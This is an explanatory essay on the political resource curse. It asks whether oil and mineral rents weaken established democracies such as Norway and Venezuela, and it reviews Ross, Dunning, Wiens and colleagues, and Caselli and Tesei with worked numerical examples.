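# Natural resource wealth and the fate of established democracies

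## What are resource rents, and when does a democracy count as established?

The political resource curse is the claim that income from oil, gas or minerals makes governments less democratic or less accountable to their citizens. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2015) found hundreds of academic studies of this claim from 2001 to 2013 alone. Most of them deal with countries that were dictatorships when the income began. Its effect on countries that already elect their governments is a separate question, and there are far fewer cases to study.

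Norway and Venezuela were both democracies when the oil boom of the 1970s reached them, and both have earned large sums from oil since. Norway is still a democracy, but Venezuela stopped being one under Hugo Chávez, who won the presidency in 1998, and his successor, Nicolás Maduro. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries from 0 to 1 on a Liberal Democracy Index. For the end of 2025, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives Norway 0.85, ranking it third of 179 countries, and Venezuela 0.04, ranking it 170th.

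Venezuela has still not returned to elections, although Maduro lost power after a US military operation in January 2026. In late October the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, promised elections but set no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). In mid-November, Mann (2026) reported in *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* that Rodríguez answered "I don't know" when asked about running.

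### Rents, and how they reach the state

A resource rent is the sale price of a resource minus the cost of extracting it, where that cost includes the ordinary return investors need before they put money in. If a barrel of oil costs 15 dollars to produce and sells for 70, the rent is 55 dollars. The rent exists because the oil is easy to reach and buyers also need oil from much costlier wells, which pushes the price far above 15 dollars, not because anyone did 55 dollars' worth of work.

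In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987) cites Adam Smith's point that high wages or profits cause high prices, whereas high rent is the effect of a high price. A government that depends on rent therefore depends on a price that it mostly does not control, and rents change by a larger percentage than prices do. The Rio Times listed Brent crude, the international benchmark, at about 93 dollars in mid-November 2026. At that price the same barrel yields 78 dollars of rent, so a price one third higher gives a rent about two fifths higher. If the price fell from 70 dollars to 40, a drop of 43 per cent, the rent would fall by 55 per cent to 25 dollars. A windfall is a rise in rents that a government did not earn by its own policy.

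The state can collect its part in several ways. A royalty is a share of the sale value, which the company owes whether or not it makes a profit. A profits tax takes a share of what is left after costs. If the royalty is 10 per cent and the profits tax 50 per cent, the royalty on the 70-dollar barrel is 7 dollars, the company's profit before tax is 48, and the tax takes 24. The government gets 31 of the 55 dollars and the company keeps 24. If a state company owns the field, all 55 dollars are public money, at least formally. Ross also lists signing bonuses, concession fees, transit fees and payments in oil.

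These payments often go separately to the finance ministry, the oil ministry, the state company or a provincial government, and some never reach a central account. A government can also hide revenue by underpricing the fuel it sells at home, so that part of the rent goes to motorists and appears in no budget. This makes the money hard for legislatures and auditors to follow and for researchers to count.

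Who collects the rent may matter as much as its size. Foreign companies kept much of the rent from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when most of the oil-rich governments there nationalized the industry. Ross reports that dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but that after 1979 those without oil were almost three times more likely to do so. This fits the view that the danger comes from rulers controlling the money rather than from the oil itself, although much else in world politics also changed around 1980.

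### The rentier state and the resource curse

The idea of the rentier state comes from scholars of the Middle East. Ross (2013) credits its modern meaning to Hossein Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied the term to states that receive substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns, or governments".

Beblawi made the definition stricter by requiring that rents dominate the economy, come from abroad, involve only a few people in their production, and go mainly to the government. The foreign origin matters because rent from foreign buyers can support a country that makes little else, whereas rent that citizens pay to one another needs a productive economy behind it. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition closely, with oil supplying more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and employing 2 to 3 per cent of their workers. Beblawi concluded that citizens who pay virtually no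 taxes are "far less demanding in terms of political participation", and supported this with the old slogan about taxation and representation. This was an untested observation about Gulf monarchies, and scholars have since proposed several mechanisms that could explain it.

Many writers now use the term more loosely, for any state that gets much of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its citizens. Norway does not qualify even under this looser definition, because it kept taxing its citizens heavily.

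The phrase "resource curse" is newer and comes from economics. The geographer Richard Auty first used it in print in 1993. Two years later, the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner reported that countries that depended more on resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades, and a large literature followed. Terry Karl's book *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997) extended the argument to politics, with Venezuela as its main case. The political version has since narrowed. Ross finds that petroleum is the only resource studied that is consistently associated with less democracy and worse institutions. The best-tested form of the claim therefore does not cover Botswana's diamonds or Mongolia's copper and coal.

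Researchers also have to choose between measuring resource dependence and resource abundance. Dependence is resource income as a share of government revenue or GDP. Abundance is the absolute amount of that income, usually per head. If two countries each earn 1,000 dollars per person from oil, but one has a GDP of 4,000 dollars per person and the other 50,000, dependence as a share of GDP is 25 per cent in the first and 2 per cent in the second.

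Measuring a country's dependence on oil rather than its abundance can make a resource curse appear where none exists. If a bad government ruins the farms and factories, dependence on oil rises even if the country produces no more of it, so "dependent" countries will tend to have bad governments. Ross makes a related point about exports, which is that poor countries burn less of their own fuel and so export more of it. Measuring abundance per head avoids this problem, but it is less closely tied to the theory, which is about where a government's money comes from. It is also biased, because companies explore less where politics is violent or arbitrary. Rich democracies receive about ten times more foreign mining investment per square kilometre than the developing world. Output figures therefore understate the resources of badly governed countries, which should make a curse harder to find.

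### Four outcomes, two kinds of measure

The statement that oil harms democracy can mean at least four things, and the literature often runs them together.

- Failure to democratize: a dictatorship stays a dictatorship.
- Democratic breakdown: a country stops choosing its government in competitive elections.
- Executive aggrandizement: an elected leader removes the limits on the office step by step, often by legal means such as a new constitution or a reorganized court.
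- Weaker accountability without a change of regime: elections stay competitive, but voters, courts, legislatures and auditors check the government less than they did.

In everyday use, erosion means a gradual decline that may stop short of breakdown. Nord and colleagues call any decline that starts in a democracy "backsliding", and call it breakdown only if it ends in autocracy.

Evidence for one outcome is weak evidence for another, since oil money that helps a king stay on the throne may not help a president cancel an election. It can also be unclear which outcome a finding supports. Ross describes seven studies of regions and towns in which windfalls, or transfers that work like them, kept elected local officials in office longer, and notes that whether this stabilizes or undermines democracy is partly a matter of interpretation.

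How a study measures democracy determines which outcomes it can detect. One kind of measure is a yes-or-no regime code. *A Complete Dataset of Political Regimes, 1800-2007*, by Boix, Miller and Rosato, counts a country as democratic if it chooses its leaders in free and fair elections and gives the vote to more than a set share of its people. The updated version from QoG, a data archive in Gothenburg, runs to 2020 and covers 222 countries. This kind of code suits the study of breakdown, which it records as a change from yes to no, but it does not change when a president takes over the courts and still holds fair elections.

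The other kind is a scale. The Polity IV Project rates states from -10, a hereditary monarchy, to +10, a consolidated democracy, and recommends treating +6 and above as democratic. Our World in Data describes the top group as countries where open, competitive elections choose a chief executive who faces comprehensive institutional constraints. *A Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy* (2015) classes Polity as an ordinal measure, meaning that its scores rank countries but the steps between scores may not be equal. A move from 5 to 6 may be a larger change than one from 9 to 10. Polity's data stop at 2018, and its US government funding ended in early 2020, according to UCF's *The Polity Project*, a university library guide. The data therefore don't cover Guyana's oil boom, which began at the end of 2019.

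V-Dem's indices run from 0 to 1. The Liberal Democracy Index combines an electoral part (fair elections, free association, free expression) with a liberal part (courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, civil liberties, the rule of law). V-Dem says that five or more experts typically rate each indicator, so that no single opinion decides a score. A country's scores on the two parts can diverge, as they do in the countries that matter most for this subject.

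| Country, end of 2025 | Regime type | Liberal Democracy Index | World rank, electoral part | World rank, liberal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Liberal democracy | 0.85 | 2 | 6 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Liberal democracy (borderline) | 0.67 | 31 | 42 |
| Botswana | Electoral democracy | 0.52 | 59 | 62 |
| Mongolia | Electoral democracy (borderline) | 0.42 | 82 | 63 |
| Ecuador | Electoral democracy | 0.39 | 70 | 100 |
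| Bolivia | Electoral democracy | 0.35 | 71 | 110 |
| Guyana | Electoral democracy (borderline) | 0.33 | 83 | 102 |
| Venezuela | Electoral autocracy | 0.04 | 147 | 172 |

In figures from Nord and colleagues, Bolivia and Ecuador rank above Mongolia on elections but far below it on checks on the executive. A yes-or-no measure of democracy would very likely put all three in the same category.

Small changes in V-Dem's scores may reflect only disagreement among experts. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-off points between its regime types arbitrary and note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the index from 2024 to 2025. When researchers use a regime code instead, breakdowns in oil-rich democracies are so rare that one or two countries can decide a result.

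### Which democracies were established before the money came?

A democracy counts as established if it had competitive elections and working limits on the executive before the rents arrived or surged. The order matters because a democracy that developed after the oil arrived may itself be a product of the oil, so its later failure is weak evidence of how a windfall affects institutions that developed without one. In the data, this roughly means a "yes" on the regime code, or at least +6 on Polity, in the years before the surge.

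Many countries meet the democratic half of the test. Canada, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands all produce oil, gas or minerals, but the rents there are modest beside the rest of the economy and the tax system. Very few countries meet it and also have rents large enough to pay for a sizeable part of government:

- Norway, a parliamentary democracy for generations before its first oil in 1971.
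- Botswana, which held its first general election in 1965 and opened its first large diamond mine in 1971. It passes narrowly, with only a few years of elections behind it.
- Trinidad and Tobago, which had elected governments from independence in 1962. It had produced oil since early in the century, so it passes on the price surge of 1973 and 1974 and not on the arrival of oil.
- Venezuela, with competitive elections from 1958. Its oil industry dates from the 1910s and 1920s, so it too passes only on the surge.

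The words "or surged" affect which countries qualify. If the test required democracy before any rents at all, Trinidad and Tobago and Venezuela would drop out, leaving only Norway and Botswana, which are both still democracies. With the looser wording, the sample has four countries and one breakdown. Both samples are too small to estimate a rate of breakdown.

Ecuador, Bolivia, Mongolia and Guyana are borderline cases. Each held competitive elections before its most recent boom, but their democracies were young, and it is debatable how well their courts and legislatures restrained the executive. They are better evidence on executive aggrandizement than on the fall of established democracies.

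Most of the research is not about established democracies. The firmest finding in Ross's review is that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable, an effect that appears only after the 1970s. An analysis Ross cites pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. Ross calls the effect on existing democracies "more ambiguous". Some studies find that oil stabilizes them, others find no effect, and a few find that the result depends on the country's wealth and the strength of its institutions.

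Ross's main chart covers 61 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 and 43 that became independent later and started out under authoritarian rule. No country on the chart with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully moved to democracy. Norway and Venezuela were democracies in 1960, so neither is on the chart.

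## Why would a government that needs fewer taxes answer less to its citizens?

The usual answer is that representative government began as a trade. Rulers in early modern Europe needed money for wars, and people with money could hide it, move it or refuse to hand it over. Rulers therefore granted concessions such as regular parliaments, a vote on new taxes and safer property. This trade is known as the fiscal bargain, and the historical sociologist Charles Tilly made it a large part of his account of how European states formed.

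### The fiscal bargain

England is the standard case. *Building Leviathan* (Brautigam 2002) describes barons who demanded a greater say in government and better protection of their property, and had both by 1688, when Parliament's allies drove out James II. Brautigam quotes the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas, who thought the key was "the inability of the Crown successfully to enlarge fiscal revenues".

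Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien turned the idea into a formal model in 1985. In the model, a ruler who wants revenue taxes people whose assets differ in how easily they can be moved out of reach. The owners of the most mobile assets get the most influence over policy, because taxing them against their will brings in little. A merchant with ships and credit therefore has more influence than a farmer with a field.

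In 1989, Douglass North and Barry Weingast extended the argument to lenders. Before 1688, English kings had forced people to lend and had often repaid late, so few people lent to them willingly. Once Parliament controlled taxes and spending, lenders could believe the promise to repay. Giving up power thus let the Crown borrow more, and government debt rose from about 1 million pounds in 1688 to nearly 17 million in 1697.

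Oil is at the opposite end of Bates and Lien's scale from the merchant's ships. The political scientist Thad Dunning points out in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that an oil field can't be moved, is concentrated in one place, and costs its operator a great deal before it produces anything. The state can therefore take a large share of the income without many people's consent.

Boucoyannis (2013) disputes this history in *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation*, noting that the American colonists did not win representation by making their taxes conditional on it. They overthrew British rule and then drew on institutions they already had. Boucoyannis (2015) argues that representation emerged where the state was already strong, which does not fit the picture of a weak king pleading for funds. If so, rulers' need for money did not produce parliaments by itself, and there is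 less reason to expect parliaments to weaken when that need goes away.

Suppose two governments each spend 100 a year. The first raises 90 from taxes and 10 from oil, and the second raises 30 from taxes and 70 from oil. If taxpayers withhold a fifth of what they owe, the first government loses 18 and the second loses 6. The second can make up its loss if oil income rises by about 9 per cent. The first would need its oil income to almost triple, so it will probably have to cut spending, borrow or negotiate with taxpayers.

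The second government still depends on foreign oil buyers. If oil income falls by a fifth, it loses 14, while the first loses only 2. But foreign oil buyers do not ask for a say in how the country is run, as taxpayers might. The second government has more fiscal independence, meaning it is better able to pay for what it does without the taxes or economic cooperation of most citizens.

### What rents could change, and how Ross tested it

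In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to try to measure how oil affects democracy. Ross converted Polity scores to a scale from 0 to 10 and tested whether oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted a country's score five years later. The test controlled for the country's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A state with oil exports of about 45 per cent of GDP, such as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, would lose about 1.5 points.

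Ross then added a measure of each mechanism in turn. If oil affects democracy partly through low taxes, for example, taxes should predict democracy, and the estimated effect of oil should shrink once the calculation includes them.

Ross argues that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government, which he calls the taxation effect. He measured taxation as the percentage of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains. Each extra percentage point was associated with a democracy score 0.02 higher, so the 60-point gap between the two governments above would correspond to a difference of about 1.2 points. Including taxes in the analysis reduced the effect of oil by 17 per cent, which leaves most of it to other causes.

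The link between taxes and democracy disappeared when Ross looked at taxes two or three years earlier instead of one, and Ross concluded that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all. That fits a tax protest better than a slow negotiation over institutions. Ross also argued that democracy was unlikely to be causing the high taxes, since taxes are unpopular with voters, but people may pay more willingly to a government they chose, which would produce the same pattern.

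Ross returned to the question in 2004 with *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, which tested whether people demand representation when taxes rise relative to their incomes or when taxes rise relative to the services they get. The data, again for 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, supported only the second version. This suggests that people object to a bad deal more than to a heavy tax. Rents let a government offer a very good deal, as with the second government above, whose citizens pay 30 and receive 100.

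Citizens of an established democracy can vote a government out whether or not they pay tax, so withholding money is no longer their main way to hold it accountable. Low taxes could still weaken accountability by making citizens less interested in how the government spends money that did not come from them. Researchers have since tested this possibility in experiments on taxpayers.

Governments with oil money can also buy support. Ross measured this by government consumption, meaning day-to-day spending on goods, services and wages as a share of GDP. Higher government consumption was associated with less democracy, about as strongly after three years as after one, but it accounted for only 7 per cent of oil's effect. The measure is crude because it counts a teacher's salary the same way as a job for a party loyalist.

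This mechanism can also operate in a democracy. An elected government can raise pensions or hire supporters before a vote, and resource rents let it do so without raising taxes. It is harder to say when this is a failure of accountability, because elections are meant to let voters reward a government for spending they like. Accountability weakens when the government directs the money to its own supporters, or when voters credit it for a high oil price.

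Ross proposes that a resource-rich state keeps business associations, unions and civic bodies from becoming independent enough to press for rights, which he calls the group-formation effect. He had no direct measure of such groups, so he used the size of government relative to the economy instead. Larger governments were associated with less democracy, but accounting for government size did not change the estimated effect of oil.

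Established democracies already have parties, unions and newspapers, so a government would have to make existing groups dependent on it, for example through public jobs and contracts. Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, reports that the three richest Gulf oil exporters can give public jobs to most citizens who graduate from school or college. Norway could afford something similar but did not do it, and its public sector employs a smaller share of workers than Denmark's.

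A government can use resource rents to pay for soldiers and police to coerce its citizens. Ross gives the example of the Republic of Congo, where an oil boom in the 1990s helped the government build up the armed forces and train a special presidential guard. Across countries, oil exporters spent more on their militaries, but military spending had only a marginally significant link to democracy and explained about 6 per cent of the effect of oil. The size of the armed forces did not help explain the effect. Mineral exporters, by contrast, spent less on their militaries.

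Using resource money to pay for repression is the mechanism that applies least well to an established democracy. A government that orders soldiers to stop an election has already ended the democracy, and until then courts and legislatures limit what it can order. Money can still buy officers' loyalty, which would matter if an elected president later tried to stay in office illegally.

**The value of office.** Ross did not test this mechanism. Whoever governs the second country above controls 70 of oil income as well as the power to tax. An incumbent who loses an election there gives up more than one in the first country, and rivals have more reason to take power by force. Incumbents also have more money to defend themselves. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei later formally modeled the incumbent's choice between facing competition and paying to prevent it. The mechanism applies to presidents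 as much as to kings, because it requires only that the officeholder control the money.

All these tests have a weakness that matters for established democracies. In a footnote, Ross reports that the oil result disappears in a fixed-effects model, which compares each country with its own past instead of with other countries. The original result may therefore reflect lasting differences between oil states and other countries more than the effect of oil on any one state.

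Ross also found that oil did less damage in richer countries. In the model, a new field exporting 10 billion dollars of oil a year lowered the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person was 800 dollars, but by only 0.16 points if it was 8,000. Ross noted that large discoveries had no visible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

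### Does representation lapse when the need for tax ends?

The fiscal bargain is a theory about how people won representation, and it does not imply that they lose it when the government stops needing their money. A parliament that began as a way to approve taxes also does other work. By the time oil revenue arrives, parliament may have defenders whose reasons are unrelated to tax, such as parties that expect to win the next election and judges whose posts depend on the constitution.

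One reply is that institutions need continued defence, and control of money is one way to defend them. A legislature can refuse to pass a budget, for example. But if the second government's 70 of oil income goes through a state company that the legislature does not control, a refusal holds back only the 30 that comes from taxes. The legislature then loses most of its leverage over the executive without any change to the constitution. How much this matters depends on who legally controls the oil account, which varies from country to country.

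Another reply is that an elected incumbent can spend rents on staying in office. Citizens can still vote, but challengers have to compete with someone who can offer benefits without raising taxes to fund them. Over time, the incumbent may win the majority needed to replace judges or rewrite the constitution. I find both replies more convincing for executive aggrandizement than for sudden breakdown, since they describe a gradual loss of limits on the executive.

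The political scientist Michael Herb doubted the link in *No Representation without Taxation?* (2005). Oil makes countries richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so the fair comparison is with the same country had it never found oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2007) explains that Herb estimated how much poorer each oil state would have been and then how democratic a country that poor would be. He found that oil's net harm to democracy was negligible. The democracy score of the surrounding region did predict a country's own score. *Does the rentier state stifle democracy?* (2005), a post on the blog Emirates Economist, sets Herb's abstract beside Ross's.

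Herb measured the share of government revenue that comes from resources, which reflects the fiscal bargain more directly than Ross's export figures, so the weak result is more damaging to the theory. The regional finding is harder to interpret, because oil states cluster in the Middle East. If oil helped make the whole region undemocratic, the regional score already contains part of oil's effect. When Ross added variables for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, the effect of oil shrank by about 40 per cent.

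By 2017 Herb had come to think that rents affect democracy through many mechanisms and that their effect depends heavily on the country. Herb lists Dunning's mechanism among those that favour democracy.

### Dunning's case that rents can protect democracy

Dunning starts from a different threat, a coup by the rich. In most democracies the majority is poorer than the elite and can vote to tax it. In Dunning's game, the majority first sets a tax rate and decides how to distribute the rents. The elite then decides whether to stage a coup. A coup has downsides for the elite, such as the risk of prison or exile, so the elite goes ahead only if the gain outweighs them.

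Oil income raises what the rich would gain from a coup, because whoever seizes the state gets the money. It also lowers that gain, because a majority with oil money to spend has less need to tax them. Opportunities for a coup are brief, and a majority that promises low taxes while the threat lasts may break the promise afterwards. Oil income gives the rich more reason to expect that taxes will stay low after the threat has passed.

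Some invented numbers show how the two effects compete. Suppose a coup costs the elite 20, each unit of rent replaces one unit of tax on the rich, and coup leaders keep half the rents after paying off soldiers and supporters. Without rents, the majority would take 30 from the rich in an unequal country and 10 in a more equal one. The table gives the elite's gain from a coup.

| Rents | Unequal country | More equal country |
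|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 (coup) | 10 (no coup) |
| 24 | 18 (no coup) | 12 (no coup) |
| 50 | 25 (coup) | 25 (coup) |

Moderate rents save democracy in the unequal country, where the rich had the most to fear from taxation, but only make a coup more tempting in the more equal one. Very large rents endanger democracy in both, because control of the oil money becomes a reason to seize power. This matches Dunning's two conditions under which rents are more likely to support democracy: high inequality outside the resource sector and less economic dependence on the resource.

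Dunning's evidence comes partly from Latin America, where oil and other resources are associated with more democracy in data that follow countries over time. In case studies of Bolivia, Chile, Ecuador and Venezuela, democracy also became more stable as resource rents rose. Venezuela's democracy survived the 1960s and 1970s, when coups ended many others in South America, but became less stable after oil revenue collapsed in the 1980s. Dunning also uses Botswana as a case outside the region.

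In a chapter called *The Democratic Effect of Rents*, Dunning accepts that, worldwide, the net effect of oil is to promote authoritarianism when the conditions are at their average values. He also accepts that other theories could explain the statistics, so his argument depends heavily on the case studies, which cover few countries, mostly in one region.

Other research supports part of the argument. Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, found that democracies with more nontax revenue taxed their elites less, and that such revenue was associated with greater stability in both democracies and dictatorships.

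Rents lower taxes in both the fiscal bargain and Dunning's theory, but the theories differ on whose tax cut matters. Under the fiscal bargain, ordinary citizens lose a reason to watch the government, which endangers democracy. Dunning's theory identifies a benefit, because the rich lose a reason to overthrow the government when their taxes fall. Both effects can occur in the same country at the same time.

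Dunning's theory also does not easily fit Norway and Venezuela. Norway is far more equal, so judging by inequality alone, oil should have helped its democracy less. Norway's lower dependence on oil could make up the difference, but the gap in dependence was not large in Ross's figures for 1995, which put fuel exports at 13 per cent of GDP in Norway and 19 per cent in Venezuela. In the simple version of the game, only the rich can end democracy. This leaves out the threat, more familiar since, that the majority's own elected leader, who controls the oil money, will end it.

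## Do resource-rich democracies break down more often?

Several research teams have analyzed dictatorships and democracies separately using the same data. Most found that resource income helps dictatorships last and has no clear effect on whether democracies survive. The result for democracies is less certain, because few democracies have depended heavily on resource income and democracies rarely break down.

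### The yearly odds of staying a democracy

Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, used data on 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 to test whether a country's resource income in one year helps predict whether it will be a democracy the next year. They classed each country in each year as a democracy or an autocracy, meaning any dictatorship, and let the effect of resource income differ between the two. They expected a difference because democracies already have institutions that let citizens hold leaders to account. They reasoned that resource income comes too late to stop these institutions from forming, and that citizens can check how the government spends it.

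The theory concerns the share of government revenue that comes from resources, but Haber and Menaldo had collected that figure for only 19 countries. Wiens and colleagues therefore used the value of resource production as a share of GDP, once for oil alone and once for oil, gas, coal and metals together. Where both measures exist, they match fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 for oil and 0.65 for all resources. The value of production includes extraction costs and company profits, so it overstates what reaches the government.

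The team used a logit model, which works with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 99 per cent chance means odds of 99 to 1. For all resources together, where the data run from 1901 to 2006, the part of the model that concerns resources is:

log odds of being a democracy this year = −5.13 × R + 4.88 × R × D + other terms

R is last year's resource income as a share of GDP. D is 1 if the country was a democracy last year and 0 if it was an autocracy. The other terms include income per person, economic growth and civil war. The coefficient on R is −5.13 in an autocracy, where the 4.88 drops out, and −5.13 + 4.88 = −0.25 in a democracy. If resource income rises by ten percentage points of GDP, R rises by 0.1, so the log odds change by a tenth of these amounts.

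| | Autocracy last year | Democracy last year |
|---|---|---|
| All resources: coefficient | −5.13 | −5.13 + 4.88 = −0.25 |
| Ten more points of GDP multiply the odds of democracy by | 0.60 | 0.975 |
| Oil only: coefficient | −6.56 | −6.56 + 5.94 = −0.62 |
| Ten more points of GDP multiply the odds of democracy by | 0.52 | 0.94 |

In this model, a typical democracy has about a 1 per cent chance of breaking down in a given year. If resource income rises by 10 percentage points of GDP, that risk rises to about 1.03 per cent. Over 30 years, if nothing else changed, the total risk would rise from 26 to 27 per cent. In a typical autocracy, the same increase in resource income cuts the yearly chance of becoming a democracy from about 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

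The estimate for democracies, −0.25, has a wide margin of error, however. The published standard errors imply that its own standard error is about 1.4, if the estimates for the two kinds of regime are treated as independent, which is only roughly right. The true figure could then plausibly lie between −2.9 and +2.4. Ten more points of GDP would raise the 30-year risk of breakdown from 26 to 33 per cent at the low end of that range, and lower it to 21 per cent at the high end. The data therefore rule out a curse as strong as the one in autocracies, but not a modest curse or blessing.

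The margin is wide partly because breakdowns are rare. In all the data, democracies turned into autocracies only 72 times, against 121 changes in the other direction. The democracies in the data also did not depend much on resources. Wiens and colleagues calculated the effect at two levels of dependence, 5 and 25 per cent of GDP. Every country in their highly dependent group, which includes Kuwait, Qatar and Equatorial Guinea, was an autocracy. They add in a note that Norway had the highest average of any democracy, at 7.3 per cent, so the estimate for highly dependent democracies applies to no actual democracy. It comes from fitting a line mostly to countries with little resource income and extending it far beyond their range. The ten-point calculation above has the same weakness, since ten more points would take even Norway to 17 per cent.

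Norway's top ranking is hard to reconcile with Ross's figure of 19 per cent for Venezuela, unless the ranking excludes countries that were also autocracies at some time. Either way, the model is based on little data about the kind of country that matters most here.

Half of the countries studied by Wiens and colleagues never changed regime (58 were always autocracies and 25 were always democracies). A fixed-effects model would drop all 83, because they show no change to explain. To keep them, the researchers used a random-effects model, which assumes that a country's unmeasured traits are unrelated to its resource income. That assumption is doubtful for democracies, because companies' preference for well-governed countries can hide some of the harm that resources do. However, Wiens and colleagues tested for systematic differences between the two kinds of model and found none. Their results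 were also consistent across other measures of democracy and separate samples from before and after 1979.

### When a small windfall does nothing and a large one does a lot

In the logit model, each extra point of resource income changes the log odds by the same amount. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, instead start from the idea that rents tempt an incumbent to cling to power only above a threshold.

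In Caselli and Tesei's model, the incumbent receives a fixed amount of rents each period and divides it between consumption and what they call self-preservation, which can mean vote buying, pressure on journalists or, at worst, violence. A challenger then tries to take over. The more the incumbent has spent on self-preservation, the less likely the challenger is to succeed. They call the country a democracy if the incumbent spends nothing on self-preservation and an autocracy otherwise.

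Each unit of self-preservation costs the incumbent one unit of consumption. The benefit is a better chance of keeping office, multiplied by what office is worth. Since office is worth more when rents are larger, there is a level of rents below which even the first unit is not worth spending. Rearranged slightly, their formula for that level is:

threshold = (1 − β(1 − Ω)) / (βΩδ) − Θ

Here β is how much the incumbent values the next period relative to this one, Ω is the challenger's chance of winning a fair contest, and Θ is the value of holding office apart from the money. The effectiveness of self-preservation is δ. If δ is 0.03, the first unit cuts the challenger's chance by about 3 per cent. With invented values of 0.8 for β, 0.5 for Ω, 0.03 for δ and 20 for Θ, the threshold is 0.6 / 0.012 − 20 = 30.

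| Rents | Benefit of the first unit spent on self-preservation | Amount spent | Challenger's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 50% |
| 28 | 0.96 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.40 | about 12 | 34% |

A rise in rents from 20 to 28 changes nothing, because the first unit still brings back less than it costs, but a rise to 50 ends democracy as the model defines it. The model predicts no effect only for increases that leave rents below the threshold. Caselli and Tesei conclude that a large windfall can turn a democracy into an autocracy, and that countries near the threshold are the most vulnerable.

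The threshold can differ between countries. If people resist abuses of power more strongly, so that each unit of self-preservation is a third less effective (δ is 0.02), the threshold in the example rises from 30 to 55 and the windfall of 50 does no harm. Caselli and Tesei suggest that something like this may explain Norway. They add in a footnote that if spending on public services is a better way to stay in office than repression, the incumbent never represses, however large the rents.

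Two simplifications limit how well the model applies to established democracies. It assumes that the incumbent controls all the rents, with no legislature or state company to limit that control. It also has no category for a damaged democracy, so it counts an elected president who buys a few votes as a mild autocrat.

### What price rises did to 131 countries

To test the idea, Caselli and Tesei identified the main export commodity of 131 countries and followed its world price between 1962 and 2009. World prices are useful because one country's politics rarely affects them. A fall in Guatemala's democracy score, for example, is unlikely to raise the price of coffee. Caselli and Tesei then checked whether a country's Polity score changed after the price of its commodity had risen over several years. They classified countries as autocracies or democracies by their score four years earlier,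 and controlled for each country's own trend and for changes common to all countries in a given year.

The estimated effect of price growth on the Polity score was −0.42 for the average autocracy (standard error 0.19) and +0.13 for the average democracy (standard error 0.18). If the price rises by 10 per cent a year for three years, the autocracy's score falls by about 0.04 points the next year. The democracy's score rises by about 0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and any fall within the margin of error is at most about 0.02 points. This result is more precise than that of Wiens and colleagues and depends less on assumptions about what makes countries different.

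Many of the 131 countries hardly depend on their main commodity, which is maize for the United States and pigs for Denmark, so one would expect little effect there. But in the 65 countries where the commodity mattered most, the estimate for democracies stayed positive and rose to +0.42 (standard error 0.31). Among the 30 countries whose main export was oil, it was +0.22 (standard error 0.23). For the part of the Polity score that records limits on the executive, which runs from 1 to 7, the estimate for democracies was almost exactly zero (+0.01).

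These are averages over ordinary price movements, so they are a poor way to detect a threshold. If one democracy in thirty breaks down after a very large boom and the others do not react, the average effect will be close to zero. The study also counts a country as a democracy if its Polity score is zero or above, although Polity's guidance sets the line at +6. Its democracies therefore include many countries whose elections or courts were already weak, and exclude some that had only recently fallen below zero.

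In their introduction, Caselli and Tesei cite Norway as a democracy that windfalls did not affect, and list Venezuela with Nigeria among the unstable autocracies whose politics windfalls changed. But Venezuela was an established democracy when Chávez took office. If it counts as a democracy that became an autocracy during a boom, it contradicts the claim that windfalls do not affect democracies, though it would still fit their model as a country that the boom pushed over the threshold.

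### Does oil protect democracies?

Morrison and some other researchers have found that resources make democracies more stable, and Wiens and colleagues report that Benjamin Smith found the same in 2004. Dunning's argument about taxing the rich would explain this, but the result is hard to interpret because of how Smith and Morrison measured stability. They counted a regime change whenever a country's Polity score rose or fell by at least three points within three years. When Wiens and colleagues applied that rule to their own data, they got 3,537 upward and 633 downward changes, compared with 121 and 72 actual changes of regime. The rule counts a democracy as unstable if its president shuts down the courts, but it can also count a young democracy as unstable for strengthening them. Fewer such changes in oil-rich democracies could therefore mean less progress as well as less decline.

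Kevin Tsui also analyzed democracies and autocracies separately in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, his 2011 study of oil discoveries. Caselli and Tesei describe his results as consistent with theirs, though Tsui relied on comparisons between countries and looked only at oil.

In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Benjamin Smith and David Waldner go further, arguing that the political resource curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They consider the small Gulf emirates a case of survivorship bias, which arises when researchers see only the cases that lasted. Without oil, some of these emirates might not exist as separate states, so counting each of them as a dictatorship that oil kept alive exaggerates oil's effect on dictatorships generally. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this, the evidence for a curse disappeared.

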